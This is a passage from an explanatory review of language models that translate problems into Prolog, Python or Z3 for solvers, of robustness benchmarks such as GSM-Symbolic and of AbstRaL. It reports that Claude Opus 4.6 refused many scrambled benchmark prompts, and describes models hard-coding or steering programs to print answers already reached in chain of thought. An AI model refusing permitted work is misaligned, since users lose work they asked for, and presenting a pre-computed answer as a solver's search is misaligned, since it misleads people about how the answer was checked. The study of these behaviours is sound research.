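*RULEBREAKERS* (2024) has a shorter example. Suppose Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and we then learn that she is not in Sweden. A standard rule of logic eliminates the second possibility, which leaves Stockholm. Most people would conclude that something is wrong with the information, because Stockholm is in Sweden. If the model added that fact as a third premise, a solver would find the contradiction too, but it is hard to predict which of the many things everybody knows will matter.

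Logic grids avoid this difficulty almost completely. Their text states that each house has a different occupant, a rule the model had to supply itself in the seating puzzle with Ann, Bob and Cy. School word problems fall in between, because they rarely mention, for example, that a truck can't make half a trip.

He and Wang also identify sentences with several clauses as hard to translate, such as one saying that when plants absorb carbon dioxide from the air, the amount in the air falls. They say claims about what is possible or necessary are difficult too, because they need extra logical definitions that a model may not write correctly.

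Missing knowledge probably doesn't account for the whole 54-point loss on EntailmentBank. GPT-4o had to use Prolog there without seeing a worked program, and on the logic grids a worked program roughly doubled its Prolog score. Some of the failures may therefore come from clumsy code. An example could help the model write neater rules, but the model would still have to work out which unstated facts a new question needs.

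### Stating relations or giving instructions

An *imperative* program gives the computer steps to carry out, while a *declarative* program states what must be true and leaves the solver to work out the steps. In a study by He and Wang, GPT-4o tended to write imperative programs, even in Prolog, unless the prompt included a declarative example.

In one question from GSM-Reversed, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, Daisy has $50 more than Samantha, and the three have $400 altogether. How much does Carmen have? Without an example, GPT-4o wrote a program that calculates

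(400 − (25 + 50)) / 3

which is about $108.33. GPT-4o had rearranged the equation itself and lost a 25 on the way. Daisy has $75 more than Carmen, so the three have 3X + 100 dollars, where X is Carmen's amount, and X is 100. The interpreter did the arithmetic correctly, but the mistake was already in the line it received.

With a declarative example in the prompt, GPT-4o stated each relation as it appears in the story:

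Samantha = X + 25

Daisy = Samantha + 50

X + Samantha + Daisy = 400

The solver then found that X = 100. *Reliable Reasoning Beyond Natural Language* (2024) had already argued for Prolog partly on the grounds that the model does not have to work out the order of the operations or the intermediate results.

The order of the lines in such a Prolog program usually doesn't affect its meaning, so *Arithmetic Reasoning with LLM* (2024) also trains models on versions of each program with the facts and goals reordered. The extra versions raised the accuracy of three models on GSM8K from 41.5% to 51.0%, from 55.0% to 59.0% and from 66.3% to 70.2%.

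More elaborate programs also create more opportunities for mistakes. In another of He and Wang's examples, a farmer buys 42 bales of hay weighing X pounds each and 1,350 pounds of other feed. A truck that carries 2,250 pounds needs two trips, and the question asks for the largest possible X. GPT-4o's first program defined several rules, including one that rounds the number of trips up, and then tried values of X from 1 upwards. The program would return 22, the first value that requires two trips, although the largest is 75.

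The declarative version set the total weight divided by 2,250 equal to 2, which gives 75. It left out the rule that the number of trips must be whole, but the answer was still correct because two full trucks carry the largest load. If the question had asked for the smallest X, the same omission would have produced a wrong answer.

### What one worked program adds

The table compares GPT-4o's accuracy without a worked program in the prompt and with one.

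| Problems | Prolog | Python |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Reversed | 76.2% → 87.8% | 87.6% → 87.5% |
| GSM-Hard | 71.3% → 78.0% | 75.7% → 72.6% |
| ZebraLogic, all puzzles | 28.9% → 58.8% | 38.1% → 71.7% |

The example made no useful difference to Python's scores on the arithmetic problems and lowered its GSM-Hard score by 3 points. Prolog's scores improved everywhere, partly because the example helped GPT-4o avoid syntax errors. Without the example, GPT-4o's Prolog scored 49% on GSM-Hard with one attempt and 71% with up to ten. With the example, it scored 73% on the first attempt.

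On the logic grids, giving the model an example helped more than the solver did. Chain of thought averaged 28.2%. Writing Python without an example raised this by 10 points, and adding an example raised it by another 34. On the easy puzzles, GPT-4o did worse with a solver than with chain of thought until it had an example.

The example was a ZebraLogic puzzle with three houses, so GPT-4o could keep the structure of the example's program and replace the names and clues. Someone who has an unfamiliar type of problem and no good program to show the model should expect results closer to those without an example. Without one, GPT-4o with Python still scored 26.5% on hard puzzles, about three times its score with chain of thought.

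### Choosing a formal language

Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs* that the choice of tool affects how well a model reasons with a solver. Beiser and Penz (2025), in *Making LLMs Reason?*, attribute such differences to the formal language the model must write, not to the solver. They call the choice of that language the "intermediate language problem".

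Beiser and Penz first argue that wording affects language models even where logic makes it irrelevant. If all cats are mammals and all mammals are animals, then all cats are animals. The argument is equally valid with invented words such as "tumpus" and "wumpus", but models judge it less accurately. Beiser and Penz conclude that models cannot separate the form of a statement from its meaning.

The model doesn't have to write in the solver's own language, because a conventional program can convert one formal language into another without changing the solution. Developers can choose the language the model writes best and use meaningful names. Beiser and Penz recommend writing "if it rains, the street is wet" as Rains → WetStreet rather than p1 → p2.

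One study compared two languages for writing facts and rules: Pyke, which Logic-LM uses for some problems, and Answer Set Programming, which people commonly use for scheduling and planning. It also varied how much explanation the prompt contained. Overall accuracy differed by as much as 53.2 percentage points between set-ups, but because the prompts varied too, that figure does not measure the effect of the language alone.

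Cheng and colleagues found that a model's internal representation of an operation such as subtraction worked almost as well when they copied it into a story with unrelated wording, so the claim that models cannot separate form from meaning is too strong. Still, the evidence Beiser and Penz cite shows that wording influences models, which is enough to support their practical advice.

Converting a problem for a different solver preserves the solution but may change the time or memory needed to find it. Prolog's failures on large logic grids show how much this can matter. A sensible design would have the model write in the language it handles best, then convert the result for the solver that searches best. McGinness and Baumgartner's system for small models works this way.

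### A system that picks its own solver

Logic-LM's designers chose a solver in advance for each set of questions. This is not possible when a system receives problems of unknown types. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) have the language model choose the solver.

The model first splits the input into separate questions and labels each with a type of reasoning. A router then sends rule-based deductions to Pyke, first-order logic to Prover9, ordering puzzles to the constraint solver MiniZinc, and questions about matching patients to clinical trials to Z3. The model translates each question into the chosen solver's language and, in a final call, puts the solver's output into words.

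GPT-4o picked the expected solver for 98.0% of the questions. For each question type, the table compares its accuracy with a solver to the best result from several prompts without one, including a prompt that used symbols in the chain of thought.

| Questions | Best without a solver | With the chosen solver |
|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| ProofWriter | 60.3% | 94.7% |
| FOLIO | 76.0% | 69.1% |
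| Ordering puzzles with seven objects | 74.4% | 95.6% |
| Clinical trials | 78.0% | 82.3% |
| All five mixed together | 75.1% | 92.1% |

The solver helped most on ProofWriter's artificial rules and on the ordering puzzles, but it lowered accuracy on FOLIO, whose questions use more natural language. Xu and colleagues attribute this drop to the difficulty of writing first-order logic. Missing background knowledge may also have contributed, since Nguyen and colleagues found that models use outside facts to answer some of these questions.

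The original version of the paper claims a 27% lead over GPT-4o, while the version that Xu and colleagues published in 2026 claims 17%. The system's accuracy supports both figures because they use different baselines. GPT-4o scored 65.1% with the question alone and 75.1% when the prompt also included the router's label for the type of reasoning. The label alone therefore added 10 points, and the solvers account for the remaining 17. Step-back prompting is meant to provide a benefit similar to the label's by having the model name a principle first.

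Even that may be too high, because some of the baselines look unreasonably weak. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 2.0% by chain of thought on PrOntoQA when it had the label. Guessing on true-or-false questions would score about 50%, so most of its answers must have failed for some other reason, such as their format. GPT-4o also scored only 52.5% by chain of thought on ProofWriter, while the older GPT-4 scored 67.4% in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison.

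The system's advantage was larger when one input contained a series of different problems. Methods without a solver got 27.3% of these tasks right, and the system got up to 54.4%. Some of the difference may come from handling each question in a separate call, because a model that answers the whole series at once has more to keep track of.

### Small models that gain and small models that lose

Studies disagree on whether weak models have the most to gain from a solver. CodeLlama-13B improved from 22.1% to 38.9% on GSM8K when He and Wang had it write Python. With a worked program in the prompt, it also solved 20.0% of the hard logic grids, more than twice GPT-4o's score with chain of thought. Both results suggest that weak models gain the most, but Xu and colleagues found the opposite when they ran their system with smaller models on the five mixed types of question.

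| Model | Best without a solver | Solver system | Solver system after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 8.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.8% | 12.6% | 50.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 56.0% | 26.2% | 59.6% |

Both results are consistent with the break-even rule, under which a solver helps if a model translates more problems correctly than it can solve directly. CodeLlama translated poorly, getting 61% of GSM8K wrong even with an exact calculator, but it gained because it was even worse at solving the problems directly. Llama-3.1-8B could solve nearly half of its questions directly but rarely wrote a program that worked.

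Invalid formal descriptions caused 60% to 80% of the small models' errors. Choosing the wrong solver was a smaller problem. Llama chose the right solver 76.8% of the time, and the two Qwen models did so more than 90% of the time.

Fine-tuning on translations written by GPT-4o helped a lot, but only the Qwen model specialised in code went on to score higher with the solver than when answering directly, and by less than 4 points. The other two models still did better without the solver.

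The language the models had to write probably mattered as much as their size. Before fine-tuning, the three small models in Xu and colleagues' system scored between 0.0% and 6.1% on PrOntoQA. McGinness and Baumgartner's somewhat larger models scored at least 99.3% on the same kind of questions, but they also had three worked examples and a much simpler format to write.

Small models can also learn a difficult language with enough training. *From Reasoning to Code* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5-Coder models to solve GSM8K problems in Prolog. The 3-billion-parameter version improved its score from 0.35 to 0.78. The half-billion-parameter version started at zero without an example in the prompt, so it had no successes to learn from. With an example, it reached only 0.13. Training lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 0.81 to 0.67 when the prompt included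 an example.

Prolog itself does little to limit these scores. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) describes running a Prolog solution for each of the 7,473 problems in GSM8K's training set and comparing the result with the official answer. The two answers differed on 15 problems, and the official answer was wrong in 14 of them.

Small models have also become much better at direct reasoning since CodeLlama, so a solver now has to beat a higher accuracy. Pushkin and colleagues measured 90.9% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with only an instruction to think step by step. This is higher than any Prolog score in *From Reasoning to Code*, although the models are not identical. A gain like CodeLlama's on school mathematics is therefore unlikely now, even for a small model.

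## Does abstraction protect against changed names, numbers and distractors?

Abstraction might still be worthwhile on school problems if a model relies on familiar details and fails when a name or number changes or an irrelevant sentence is added. Gao and colleagues developed AbstRaL to address this problem. To judge whether it works, we first need to know how much these changes reduce the accuracy of models that reason directly.

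### Two ways to alter GSM8K

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. Each template replaces the names and numbers with variables and sets conditions on their values, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. The researchers generated 50 versions of each question, 5,000 in total.

Another set of questions, GSM-NoOp, adds statements that seem relevant but do not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

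Li, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Plus*, made eight versions of each of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K. GPT-4 drafted them, and human annotators corrected about 19%. In one original question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, which earns her $18. Five of the versions are surface changes:

- different numbers of the same length (20 eggs)
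- longer numbers (1,600 eggs)
- decimals or fractions ($2.50 an egg)
- new wording
- a distractor (Janet feeds two eggs to her parrot, and a neighbour gives her two to replace them)

The other three versions add a step, ask for one of the original numbers or remove a necessary fact. These edits change how the problem is solved, so a model's overall GSM-Plus score overstates its sensitivity to surface changes.

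Li and colleagues measure robustness by the *relative drop*:

(original accuracy − changed accuracy) / original accuracy

GPT-4 scored 93.3% on GSM8K and 85.6% on GSM-Plus, a relative drop of 8.2%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's relative drop was 16.9%. People did slightly better on the changed questions than on the originals. Most models did well with new wording and with numbers of the same length, but distractors lowered their accuracy much more.

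The study also has early evidence on whether writing programs makes models more robust. When the numbers changed, the relative drop was 11.8% for a 13-billion-parameter model that writes programs and 14.0% for one that reasons in words. With distractors, the drops were 40.6% and 43.9% for two program-writing models of that size, and 39.4% and 31.8% for two that reason in words. The comparison is rough because the models were trained differently, but the pattern makes sense, since an interpreter calculates correctly with any number, including one that the model should have ignored.

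### A disputed result

The table gives some of the GSM-Symbolic scores. The relative drop compares the first two columns.

| Model | 100 original questions | Names and numbers changed | Relative drop | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 21.9% | 11.2% |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 7.5% | 20.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 6.7% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 0.1% | 63.1% |
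| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had little effect on accuracy, and changing the numbers lowered it more. Adding an irrelevant statement lowered it by far the most, even when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without that statement. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

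The evidence on changed names and numbers is weaker than the paper suggests. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so Mathstral's 6-point fall could be partly luck in the choice of questions. The paper's significance test treats the original score as exact. Ivanova and colleagues object to this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in an appendix that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

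The full results also seem to contain copying errors. Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version scored 50% and 33% on the original questions, but the paper reports 25.6% for both on the changed ones, with the same standard deviation. At least one of these figures is probably wrong, so the apparent halving of Gemma-7B's accuracy is poor evidence.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the original 25 language models, using a statistical model that allows for some questions being harder than others. Accuracy changed significantly for only 8 of the 20. The researchers also found that the new questions tend to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. When they allowed for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer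 significant for four of the eight. The other 12 models were not necessarily robust, because with only 100 templates a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach significance.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

*Reasoning, Code, or Both* (Kutakh, 2026) tested whether programs protect a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, against changed names and numbers. The model answered 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions and their originals in three ways: by chain of thought, by writing a single PAL-style program, and by writing code one step at a time, seeing each result before continuing.

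| Method | Original | Changed | Relative drop | Right only on the original | Right only on the changed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.3% | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 1.7% | 31 | 14 |
| Code in steps | 96.4% | 95.0% | 1.5% | 25 | 11 |

Programs gave no protection, although Kutakh had expected a single program to be the most robust method. The differences between the methods are not significant (p = 0.096), and one template strongly affected them. In it, Allan buys 60 cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", where "the number of cannolis" could mean those he bought or all those he now has. Both code methods failed on 9 of the template's 11 changed versions and chain of thought failed on only 2, so this question may account for most of chain of thought's advantage.

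Ambiguity is a larger problem with distractors. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, describes a March 2026 test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so Opus wrote new distractors for 945 questions. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original paper. But GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the distractors to be irrelevant. On those questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

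In one rejected distractor, officials later confirmed three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which a sensible reader might well take into account. GPT-4o is one of the models from the 2024 study, so its recovery suggests that ambiguous questions caused much of the original drop. However, GPT-5.5 may have kept mainly distractors that a language model can easily recognise as irrelevant, which would make good scores on them less surprising. A second model that checked the same distractors accepted 36% of them rather than 12%, and the drop was again indistinguishable from zero.

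Some leading models also remain accurate under stranger changes. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 changes to AIME competition problems without altering the mathematics. One replaces words with their opposites and explains the new meanings, for example that "most" now means "least". Others reverse the text or write it in a zigzag, and the prompt explains how to undo this. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts.

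Two smaller open-weight models, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47% respectively. All the models handled replaced words fairly well, and the open-weight ones had the most trouble with scrambled text. A short program could unscramble the text perfectly, so these losses are better evidence for giving a model tools than for having it state an abstraction.

### How AbstRaL works

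Gao and colleagues, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, presented AbstRaL at ICLR 2026. They aimed it mainly at small models, which are hurt most by surface changes. Earlier researchers tried to make models robust by training them on many versions of each problem. AbstRaL instead trains the model to write the solution that all the versions share.

The method has four steps. On Mia's bead problem, they work as follows.

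1. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, finds the numbers that matter and replaces 20, 35 and 90 with in0, in1 and in2.
2. The trained model reads the question with these symbols and lists sub-questions: how many beads does Mia have, and how many more does she need? It then answers each in words and symbols, first quoting the quantities that it needs.
3. A simple script extracts the equations, here out0 = in0 + in1 and out1 = in2 − out0.
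4. SymPy puts the numbers back and calculates that out1 is 35.

Llama-3.3-70B rewrote GSM8K's worked solutions in this format to create the training data. The researchers kept only the rewritten solutions whose equations gave the right answer, and fine-tuned each model on them.

With fine-tuning alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.5% on questions with changed names and numbers, compared with 87.7% for ordinary chain of thought with eight examples. Gao and colleagues explain that fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce every word of a solution, including the details of its story. The model learns the format but often writes equations that do not fit a new problem.

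They therefore added reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first is a fixed amount if the equations lead to the right answer and zero otherwise. The second gives partial credit for equations that are close to the reference solution:

maximum reward × (1 − edit distance / length of the longer solution)

The edit distance is the smallest number of symbol insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one solution into the other. Mia's solution has 11 symbols, counting each variable, operator and equals sign, and the separator between the two equations. If the model writes a plus sign instead of the minus sign, the edit distance is 1 and the model gets 10/11 of the maximum. If it leaves out the blue beads and writes only out0 = in2 − in0, the distance is 7 and the model gets 4/11.

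Partial credit reflects how far off the model was, but it can be higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one. If the model writes in1 + in0 instead of in0 + in1, the answer is right, but its edit distance is 2, so it gets less partial credit than an answer with the wrong sign. The reward for a correct answer is needed to offset this. Partial credit still mattered in practice; without it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 83.2% on the changed questions, below ordinary chain of thought.

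### Accuracy with AbstRaL

The table compares five methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The first three columns of results use GSM-Symbolic's 100 original questions and their changed versions. The last two use all of GSM8K and the GSM-Plus versions of its questions with distractors added.

| Method | 100 original questions | Names and numbers changed | Relative drop | All of GSM8K | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
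| Chain of thought, eight examples | 95.0% | 87.7% | 7.7% | 91.8% | 76.3% |
| Programs, eight examples | 91.0% | 86.7% | 4.8% | 87.6% | 75.1% |
| Chain of thought with reinforcement learning | 96.0% | 88.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| Chain-of-abstraction | 71.0% | 69.7% | 1.8% | 78.1% | 57.1% |
| AbstRaL | 91.0% | 90.2% | 0.9% | 89.2% | 82.3% |

AbstRaL did best on both kinds of changed question, but it scored 2.6 points lower than ordinary chain of thought on GSM8K itself. This may be a good trade, because GSM8K has been public since 2021 and a model may have seen its questions in training, which could inflate its score. A user's own problem is new to the model and in that respect is more like a changed question.

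AbstRaL's advantage is much smaller over chain of thought with reinforcement learning, which also had extra training on GSM8K. AbstRaL scores 2.1 points higher with changed names and numbers and 0.8 points higher with distractors (about 10 of 1,319 questions), but 4.2 points lower on the original GSM8K. Reinforcement learning on ordinary solutions therefore provides nearly all the protection against distractors without the loss on the original questions. The eight-example baseline may also be too weak, since Pushkin and colleagues found that such examples lowered the score of Mathstral, another specialised mathematics model.

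AbstRaL has a clearer advantage with the smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B. When names and numbers were changed, it scored 44.6%, compared with 34.0% for chain of thought with eight examples and 32.3% after reinforcement learning on ordinary solutions. With distractors, it scored 36.5%, compared with 22.7% for chain of thought and 15.2% after reinforcement learning. It also raised the score on the original GSM8K from 42.4% to 46.7%.

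Gao and colleagues also report better results on tasks outside GSM8K and take this as a sign that learning to think abstractly has wider benefits. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of these improvements are very small. On 8 of 11 other mathematics sets, AbstRaL gained less than 1 point or nothing over the original model, and its gain on AIME 2024 amounts to one more problem out of 30. The main exception is BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 43.7% to 54.8%. The 0.5-billion-parameter model improved more consistently on mathematics.

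### A small drop can accompany a low score

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chain-of-abstraction answered 69.7% of questions correctly after their names and numbers changed, 18 points below ordinary chain of thought. Its relative drop in accuracy from the original questions was 1.8%, less than a quarter of chain of thought's. But a small drop doesn't imply high accuracy, since random guessing would produce no drop.

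The relative drop also depends on the original score. If memorised answers inflate that score, the drop grows even though the model does no worse on new problems. And because it uses only totals, it hides changes that cancel out. In Kutakh's test, writing one program led to a net loss of 17 correct answers, but the result changed on 45 questions.

Li and colleagues' second measure avoids some of these faults. It is the share of question pairs in which the model answers both the original and the changed version correctly, so a model cannot score well by being consistently wrong. GPT-4 scored 81.5% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 51.4%.

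Chain-of-abstraction had a low drop under some other changes, but with distractors its relative drop was 26.9%, the largest of the five methods. AbstRaL's was 7.7%. Both methods use placeholders, so using placeholders can't explain the difference.

### Sub-questions and distractors

Gao and colleagues removed parts of AbstRaL to find out what each contributes. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

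| Version | Names and numbers changed | Distractors | All of GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.2% | 82.3% | 89.2% |
| Without tools | 90.0% | 81.8% | 88.9% |
| Without the sub-question format | 88.1% | 66.8% | 88.6% |
| Without partial credit | 83.2% | 78.1% | 85.9% |
| Without reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 74.5% | 82.3% |
| Without surrounding context | 69.3% | 55.1% | 70.7% |

In the version without tools, Qwen did all four steps itself, and accuracy with distractors fell by only half a point. This small drop can't be due to the much larger Llama model leaving distractors out when it selected the relevant numbers.

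The version without surrounding context wrote only the bare equations. It did worst on the changed questions, as it had on GSM8K.

The sub-question format accounts for most of the resistance to distractors. In the ablation that removed it, the model still reasoned with symbols but no longer listed the sub-questions at the start or quoted the relevant quantities at each step. Its score with distractors fell by 15.5 points, to well below that of ordinary chain of thought, while its other scores hardly changed. The format probably helps because the model identifies the relevant quantities before it calculates. If the bead problem also mentioned that Mia's brother owns 12 marbles, neither sub-question would require that number.

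For this model, hiding the numbers may have made distractors more harmful. Reinforcement learning on ordinary solutions, which also work through sub-questions but keep the numbers, gave 81.5%, while a similar format with symbols gave 66.8%. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, symbols did better, with 23.6% against 15.2% for ordinary solutions. No ablation combines AbstRaL's full format with ordinary numbers, so it is unclear whether the symbols add to its protection against distractors.

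### Changing the symbols themselves

GSM-Symbolic changes the quantities in a story but keeps ordinary digits and operators. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the symbols themselves. If A stands for 0 and B for 1, the binary sum 01 + 01 = 10 becomes AB + AB = BA. The rule is the same, so a model that has learned it independently of its usual symbols should still be able to apply it.

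The benchmark measures accuracy with the original symbols and the fall in accuracy after the symbols change, which the researchers call memory dependence. Llama-3.3-70B lost 42 points when the numbers had new symbols and 11 when the operators did. Chain of thought reduced the first loss only to 37 points and increased the second to 17. The model's average accuracy with the original symbols was just 22%, so the 42-point fall must come from an easier subset of the tasks.

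The name "memory dependence" implies an explanation that the test does not establish. New symbols also make the task harder, because the model has to keep track of what each one means while it calculates. Computer science undergraduates found some of these tasks hard too, scoring 97% on one with remapped binary operations but only 47% on one with remapped text operations.

A fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that models learn particular symbols instead of the general rule. Training on remapped problems raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the binary task from 13% to 60%, but accuracy did not improve similarly on problems with a different remapping.

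Here too, a small drop in accuracy can be misleading when overall accuracy is low. *A2RBench* (2026) also replaces symbols, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 1.7 points, but it solved only 30.6% of the benchmark's tasks overall. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 5.1 points and solved 20.8%. Ma and colleagues therefore count a small drop as a sign of abstraction only when accuracy is also high.

### Why accuracy falls

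A model may fail on a changed problem because it had memorised the original, because the new numbers are harder to calculate with, or because it never identified the problem's structure. Each cause needs a different remedy, and abstraction is not always the right one.

Długosz and colleagues favour memorisation as the explanation for why Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral did worse on the changed questions. The drop appeared only with the standard GSM8K prompt, and the size of the numbers did not fully explain it. Memorisation should make answers to familiar problems less robust to changes, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break* (2026) compares how familiar problems are to reasoning models with how robust the models' answers are to changes. Answers to familiar problems were less robust in one set and more robust in another, possibly because one type of change dominated the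 second set.

Arithmetic slips probably explain the drop for Phi-2. Larger numbers lowered its accuracy, and both this effect and the drop disappeared when the model wrote code. A calculator is enough to fix such slips, but it would not have been enough for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the GSM-Plus questions with altered numbers, that model scored 84.1% with chain of thought and 88.6% with AbstRaL when it did its own arithmetic. Adding the tools raised the score only to 89.1%.

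Abstraction should help most directly when the drop comes from a failure to find the problem's structure. For one small model, Gemma-2B, the drop disappeared when the prompt's examples had separate sections for the given facts, the quantity to find and the solution. This format resembles AbstRaL's sub-questions and requires no training. The same headings made Llama 3 8B much less accurate, and it often returned no answer. Długosz and colleagues suggest that it could not follow an unfamiliar format and solve the problem at the same time.

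## Do models use the formal program, or solve the problem first?

A solver doesn't guarantee a correct answer if the program only prints one that the model has already worked out, such as "print 35" for Mia's beads. Even if the program searches for the answer, writing the program saves no effort when the model has already solved the problem.

Researchers cannot tell from accuracy scores whether a model solved the problem first, because a program that prints a right answer scores the same as one that searches for it. They have to examine what the model wrote before the program. Amonkar and colleagues noticed models solving problems first in their *Reality Check* study, and later measured this behavior in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*.

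### Measuring solver-like behaviour

They define *solver-like behaviour* as text in the chain of thought that assigns, tests or rules out values for the problem's unknowns. In the seating puzzle with Ann, Bob and Cy, "Cy can't have chair 1, so try chair 2" counts, but deciding to number the chairs from 1 to 3 or working out what "left of" means does not.

In one of the study's problems, Emily, Melissa and Frank need a half-hour meeting on a Monday, and Frank does not want to meet after 9:30. In its chain of thought, GPT-OSS-120B compared their calendars, found that only 9:00 to 9:30 worked, and gave that as the answer. It then wrote a program that tests start times against all three calendars, and the program returned the same slot. The program repeated work that had taken up 28% of the model's chain of thought.

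The study covers three reasoning models: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It leaves out Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini because their developers release at most a summary of the chain of thought. It uses 100 problems from each of four datasets, covering calendar scheduling, meeting planning, logic grids and BlocksWorld. GPT-OSS and Qwen formalised every problem twice, once in Python and once in a declarative language (PDDL for BlocksWorld and Z3 code for the rest). DeepSeek used one language per dataset because the model behind its API changed during the study. This gave 2,000 chains of thought, each with a program. The Python and Z3 prompts told the models to write a program instead of solving the problem in prose.

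DeepSeek's chains of thought averaged 26,572 tokens, too long to label by hand, so the researchers had another model, Gemma 4 31B, label each paragraph. One of the researchers labelled 110 paragraphs without seeing Gemma's labels and agreed with Gemma on 103. Gemma also judged how much of each program's answer came from the chain of thought. A person checked 40 of these judgements and agreed with 38, but had seen Gemma's evidence first, which makes agreement more likely. The labels therefore seem reliable enough to support the large differences in the study, but less reliable for rare kinds of program.

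### How much solving the models did

Solver-like behaviour appeared in 85% of the chains of thought and made up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of all cases, the solver-like paragraphs alone contained a complete answer. The share of tokens was similar across the three models, from 23% for DeepSeek to 30% for GPT-OSS, although GPT-OSS wrote only 1,892 reasoning tokens on average.

On two datasets, the amount of solving grew with the size of the problem, even though a solver should save the most work on large problems. The average rose from 3,873 solver-like tokens in the smallest third of the meeting problems to 10,971 in the largest third, and from 532 to 4,148 on the logic grids. Solving did not increase with problem size on calendar scheduling or BlocksWorld.

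Most of this effort was redundant. When the chain of thought contained solver-like behaviour, the program still computed the answer from scratch in 89% of cases for DeepSeek and 77% for the other two models. Where the researchers could compare answers, these programs agreed with the chain of thought 88% of the time.

### Four kinds of program

Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took at least part of their answer from the chain of thought. Amonkar and colleagues call this inheriting the answer. They identify three ways a program can do this and distinguish them from an independent program.

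The table illustrates all four kinds with the version of the seating puzzle in which Ann is somewhere to the left of Bob and Cy is not in chair 1. Two seatings fit, and in its chain of thought the model has settled on Ann in chair 1, Bob in chair 2 and Cy in chair 3. The last column, which comes from the study's real problems, shows how often the program was right when the chain of thought had reached a wrong answer.

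| Kind of program | What it would do with the seating puzzle | Number in the study | Right despite a wrong answer in the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | Prints "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3" | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | Puts Ann in chair 1, as the model has deduced, and searches for the other two | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | Searches all seatings, but tries Bob in chair 2 first so that it finds the model's answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
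| Independent | Searches all seatings that fit the rules | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

A hard-coded program from the meeting problems consists of four lines of text, and the last line has the user meeting Robert from 11:15 to 1:15. A partly fixed program calculates the clock times for a meeting with Barbara, but only for the itinerary the model had already chosen. Fixing part of the answer is sometimes necessary because PDDL can't express some numerical rules, so the model has to work out what they imply.

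When the answer in the chain of thought was right, programs of all four kinds were right at least 93% of the time. When that answer was wrong, a hard-coded program could only repeat the mistake, while an independent one might correct it. Steering did no harm in the two cases available, presumably because a steered program still tests every constraint.

Even independent programs correct only some wrong answers. Of the 57 that failed to correct one, 37 printed the same wrong answer as the chain of thought, probably because the model misread the problem the same way both times.

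Hard-coding was rare, and 40 of the 47 hard-coded programs were Python programs that GPT-OSS wrote for meeting problems. But 19 of the 45 hard-coded answers that the researchers could check were wrong, so a real search would have been valuable on these problems.

### Accuracy and the choice of language

Solving the problem first might serve as useful rough work, or it might distract the model from writing the program. Amonkar and colleagues compared different attempts at the same problem and found that the amount of solving had no detectable effect on accuracy. A 10-percentage-point increase in the solver-like share of the chain of thought was associated with a 0.7-point change in accuracy (95% interval −1.1 to +2.2).

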